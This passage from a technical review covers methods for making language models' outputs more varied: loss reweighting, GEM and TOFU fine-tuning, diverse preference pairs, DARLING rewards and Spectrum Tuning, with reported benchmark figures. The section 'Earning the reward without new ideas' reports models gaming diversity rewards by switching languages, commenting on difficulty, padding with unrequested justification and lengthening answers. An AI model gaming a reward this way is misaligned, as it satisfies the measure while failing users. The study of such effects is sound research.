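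Unlikelihood training can't do much to vary openings, because it penalizes words that have already appeared, and none have appeared before the first word of a text. Li, Yi and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly in *Evade the Trap of Mediocrity* that such losses reduce repetition within a text but don't add variety between texts. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), a follow-up to the original method, added reinforcement learning but still focused on repetition.

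Weighting the loss by word frequency targets common words directly. *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) also has one of the few published counts of openings. The chatbot began 72% of its test replies with "I", compared with 14% of its training replies. The model had no post-training, and greedy choice can explain much of the increase. If "I" is the most likely first word after most messages, greedy choice starts most replies with it, even if its probability is only 14%.

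Jiang, Ren and colleagues argued instead that common words dominate training because they contribute more to the total loss. One version of their loss multiplies each word's loss by a weight that falls as the word's frequency, $f$, rises:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -w(x_t)\,\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad w(i) = 1 - \frac{f_i}{\max_j f_j}$$

They then rescale the weights to average 1. The most common word gets a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from the places where that word is correct. The probabilities that minimize the weighted loss are proportional to the true probability times the weight, rather than equal to the true probability. If "water" had half the weight of the other three heron words, it would fall from 60% to 43%, and "sedge" would rise from 5% to 7%, which is more often than people use it. Greedy choice would still pick "water" because it would remain the most likely word.

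One study tested four ways of weighting the loss on film subtitles. The share of distinct words in the replies ranged from 2.9% to 5.0%, depending on how the weights were calculated. The study also stopped training when the number of distinct words stopped rising, because the model with the lowest loss usually produced replies with little variety. *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022) added the weighted loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it.

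Frequency weighting would probably harm a modern base model. Under plain sampling, GPT-2 already produces more rare words than people do, so making those words more probable would add to the excess.

Li, Yi and colleagues attribute generic text to attention, the mechanism that mixes information from earlier words into the summary of the context. They argue that when attention is spread evenly over many words, most of them common, the summary moves closer to the embeddings of common words. They added a term to the log loss that rewards concentrated attention, which increased variety in stories and headlines at similar quality. Part of their evidence is that GPT-2 wrote rare words after contexts containing fewer common words, but human text would probably show the same pattern, since technical passages contain many rare words together.

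### Fine-tuning without draining the alternatives

In pretraining, when one text raises a word's score, other texts that use similar phrases offset the rise. But supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model several times on one answer per request. If that answer uses "reeds", every pass raises the score of "reeds" and lowers the scores of "water", "grass" and "sedge", and no other example reverses the change.

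Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, proposed a different loss, called GEM:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \sum_y q(y)\log p(y) - \log p(x_t), \qquad q(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $q$ is a sharpened copy of the model's own probabilities, and the training program treats $q$ as fixed during each update. The loss raises the correct token's score and lowers the others in proportion to $q$ instead of $p$, so most of the reduction falls on the tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probabilities. The table shows the changes to the heron scores, in multiples of the learning rate, when "reeds" is correct and $\beta$ is 0.7, the value the researchers used.

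| Token | Ordinary log loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| water | −0.60 | −0.72 |
| grass | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| reeds | +0.90 | +0.94 |
| sedge | −0.05 | −0.02 |

Under GEM, "sedge" loses less than half as much as before. The push on "reeds" also weakens sooner as the word becomes more likely. If "reeds" had reached 90% and a single rival held the rest, the push on "reeds" would be 0.10 in ordinary training and 0.04 under GEM.

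Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on chat data. The entropy of its output was 0.42 with the ordinary loss and 0.76 with GEM. Two common remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise, left it at 0.41 and 0.43. The model trained with GEM solved about as many programming problems on a single attempt as the one trained with the ordinary loss (32.6% and 32.7%), and more within 100 attempts (82.5% and 75.5%), so the alternatives GEM kept were useful as well as different. Because the researchers measured variety by the overlap in words and phrases between answers, the result doesn't show whether the extra words were rare.

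Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that GEM is the same as training with the ordinary loss at a temperature of $\beta$ and then using the model at a temperature of 1. With unlimited training on varied data, GEM would therefore match an ordinary model used at a temperature of about 1.43, and "sedge" would rise from 5% to 8.7%. If the data had only one answer per request, GEM would still end up giving that answer all the probability. GEM helps because real fine-tuning stops long before the model reaches either result.

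They combined GEM with focal loss, which reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts well. The result, called TOFU, is:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -g(p)\,\beta \log p^{(\beta)}(x_t), \qquad g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

In this formula, $p$ is the model's probability for the correct token, and $p^{(\beta)}$ is the distribution at temperature $\beta$. If $\gamma$ were 2, a token that the model gave a 10% chance would count about 42 times as much as one it gave 90%. This is meant to stop the most frequent patterns in the example answers from crowding out the less frequent ones.

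Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models with each loss and had them continue short stories and answer short requests. The table gives the results for OLMo 2 13B, which started as a base model. Overlap runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score means answers to the same request share fewer words and phrases. A model scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Loss | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short requests | Quality, short requests |
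|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary log loss | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU brought overlap in stories back to the base model's level with a small drop in quality. Low overlap doesn't guarantee good text, as the last row shows. λ-PR, an earlier training loss that ignores tokens the model already predicts well, has by far the lowest overlap, but its text is worse than the base model's.

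TOFU can also make a model less reliable at maths. When Klypa and Cherednichenko used it to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average success rate per attempt on school-level problems fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, although the share of problems that the model solved at least once in repeated attempts rose from 81.7% to 88.0%. That suits a developer who can check many attempts, but not a user who reads one answer.

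Several 2026 methods try to add uncertainty only where it is useful. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding entropy at every token made the model more uncertain without helping it solve more problems in 32 attempts. Its own method raises entropy only at tokens where entropy is already high. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) also encourages entropy selectively, and its models gained 1.2 to 2.1 points in maths after later reinforcement learning. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) instead penalises entropy, on the grounds that when a program can check an answer, the model needs to find only one correct answer. None of this work on checkable tasks shows whether a model's vocabulary or openings became more varied.

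### Choosing preference pairs for variety

Preference training learns from pairs of answers, so a developer can change what it teaches by changing the pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, start from a pool of the model's answers to one request:

1. A reward model scores every answer.
2. The answers near the top score form one group, and those near the bottom score form another.
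3. From the top group, the method picks the answer least like the others. From the bottom group, it picks the one most like the others.
4. The model trains to prefer the first of these answers to the second.

The training step is the same as in DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

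$y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO would pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The new rule gives up a little reward to teach the model that good answers can be unusual.

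Lanchantin and colleagues describe three ways to measure how unusual an answer is: its probability, how often its words appear in the model's other answers, or a model's judgement. The word-frequency measure compares answers only with one another, so if the other answers all say "sedge", it will favour one that uses the more common word "grass".

In the first test, the model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The table shows the share of distinct entries among the valid outputs from 10,000 attempts.

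| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Llama with DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 100% |
| Llama with Diverse Preference Optimization | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 99.8% |

The original Llama's figures overstate its variety, because it produced fewer than half as many valid outputs, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. It used about 1,400 different names, while the new method used about 5,200. This is a large gain in variety, but the names may not be more realistic, since many real people share a name and Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare the names with those of a real population.

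The second test asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The new method produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but quality fell by 6.4%. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The new method's answers contained 58 different words, including plainly rarer ones such as "perspicacious", "ennui" and "obsidian", though the researchers did not measure word frequency. When the original Llama turned the keywords into full stories, the stories based on the new method's keywords also had more distinct words. The training had not changed that Llama, so the extra variety came from the keywords.

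### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model even if the reward treats two answers identically. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the objective itself, which is to maximise the average reward. Suppose each whole answer has its own score $u_i$ and probability $\pi_i$. Training then raises the score at a rate of:

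$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u_i} \sum_j \pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The average reward is $\bar r$. If one good answer has a probability of 50% and another has 5%, the first one's score rises ten times as fast, although both earn the same reward. The more common answer's lead keeps growing until the worse answers have no probability left to lose. The paper's remedy is to divide each answer's reward by its probability, which cancels the $\pi_i$. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outcomes and aims to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also works against the effect, but developers often keep it weak.

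DARLING, the method in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, rewards variety directly. The model writes eight answers to a request. A classifier judges which of them say the same thing, and each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by the share of the others that differ from it:

$$r'(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

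$d$ is 1 if two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. In the paper's example, two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it keeps two thirds of its reward. The remaining two jokes keep all of theirs.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real requests from WildChat and tested it on *NoveltyBench*.

| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate on a chat benchmark |
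|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

DARLING had the best quality and kept the assistant's original variety. When trained with only the quality reward, the model lost three fifths of its distinct answers. Its share of distinct four-word sequences fell by about one percentage point, so a developer who tracked only phrasing would have missed the loss of ideas.

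Reinforcement learning of this kind normally divides each answer's advantage by the group's standard deviation. When DARLING kept this step, the number of distinct answers was only 3.35. The division magnifies tiny differences in reward between answers of nearly equal quality, and those differences are mostly errors by the reward model.

### Earning the reward without new ideas

A model can earn a diversity reward by varying something that doesn't matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler version of DARLING that rewarded answers for four-word sequences the other answers lacked. On chat requests, quality was similar, but the model gave only 3.59 distinct answers out of ten. On competition maths, it often earned the reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% with no diversity reward and 26.9%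 with DARLING.

A classifier that judges meaning is harder to exploit, but it still leaves room for superficial changes. When asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons. But the user had asked for just one suggestion without the thought process, and all four new answers added a paragraph of justification, which gave them more room to differ.

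A model rewarded for variety can often raise its score just by writing longer answers. When *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) rewarded variety in all answers, including wrong ones, the answers grew very long and accuracy dropped. A length penalty shortened them, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding variety only among correct answers worked much better.

Open-ended writing has no correct answers, so researchers use a quality threshold instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards variety only in answers that meet the threshold, and separately penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and stray formatting. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares answers in pairs to avoid a numerical quality score, and combines the result with a reward for differences in meaning. It reports better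 and more varied role-play.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, built the most detailed defences. Their method, DivLM, starts by training a base model on 18 million tokens of novels and stories. It then restores the ability to follow instructions by adding back part of the difference between the original assistant's parameters and the base model's. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning with this reward:

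$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{quality}} & \text{if } R_{\text{quality}} < \tau \\ R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{diversity}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A story gets no diversity reward unless it reaches the quality threshold $\tau$. The reward covers genre, style, tone and names. The name score depends on how many other stories in the group use the same name. If "Elara" appeared in five stories out of eight, each of those stories would share the name with four of the seven others and lose 57% of the credit for it. A model could dilute this penalty by adding minor characters, so the calculation caps the number of names at the original assistant's average. It also gives stories without names a neutral score and subtracts a penalty to keep stories from getting shorter.

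DivLM's variety scores on prompts from r/WritingPrompts averaged more than 9% above those of other methods, without a loss of quality. Its reward for names is relevant to rare words because many names are rare. But for genre, style and tone, DivLM favours an even spread, which may differ from how often people write each kind of story.

### Training on many answers to the same request

Spectrum Tuning keeps the ordinary log loss and changes the data. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, collected more than 90 tasks that have many valid outputs, such as survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training text contains a description of a task followed by several outputs from the same source, in random order. The loss covers only the outputs:

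$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(y_j \mid z, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

$z$ is the description and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the outputs. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits, in the right proportions. It can use the earlier outputs to predict the later ones more precisely. Training goes through the data only once, so the model has little chance to memorise particular answers.

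To test this, Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 outputs for each of 22 tasks whose answers a program can check, and counted the distinct valid outputs. The table shows averages over versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

| Model or training | Valid, distinct outputs, description only | With three examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Standard assistant | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |
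| Loss on the first output only | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Loss on the last output only | 17.1 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary tasks with one right answer | 12.7 | 39.5 |
| Spectrum data, cut to the same size | 21.8 | 40.8 |

Learning to predict the first output matters most when a request comes without examples. The opening of an answer is the same situation, since every sample starts from one distribution. The choice of tasks also matters. In the last two rows, the varied data gave far more distinct outputs from a description alone, at equal size.

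Models trained with Spectrum Tuning are less capable assistants. Their general abilities stay close to the base model's, and they often miss instructions such as "In five words". People judged their answers to two sets of 100 open-ended requests. On one set, the tuned models gave more answers that were both valid and distinct than either the base model or the assistant. On the other, which had more precise instructions, they did about as well as the base model.

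One held-out task was to predict prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. Each model saw a description and one to three other prompts before each prompt it had to predict. The table gives the average loss for a whole prompt, and lower is better.

| Model | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.4 | 68.2 | 72.0 |
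| Standard assistant | 117 | 97.8 | 77.6 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 70.2 | 69.1 | 72.0 |

The Gemma assistant's loss is about 48 higher than its base model's, so it typically gives a real user's prompt about $10^{20}$ times less probability. Spectrum Tuning avoids nearly all of that increase but doesn't improve on the base model. UserLM-8b, which was trained on real users' messages, has a similar advantage over assistants. This test measures how well each model predicts prompts that people wrote, not how often the models' own prompts would use rare words or begin alike.
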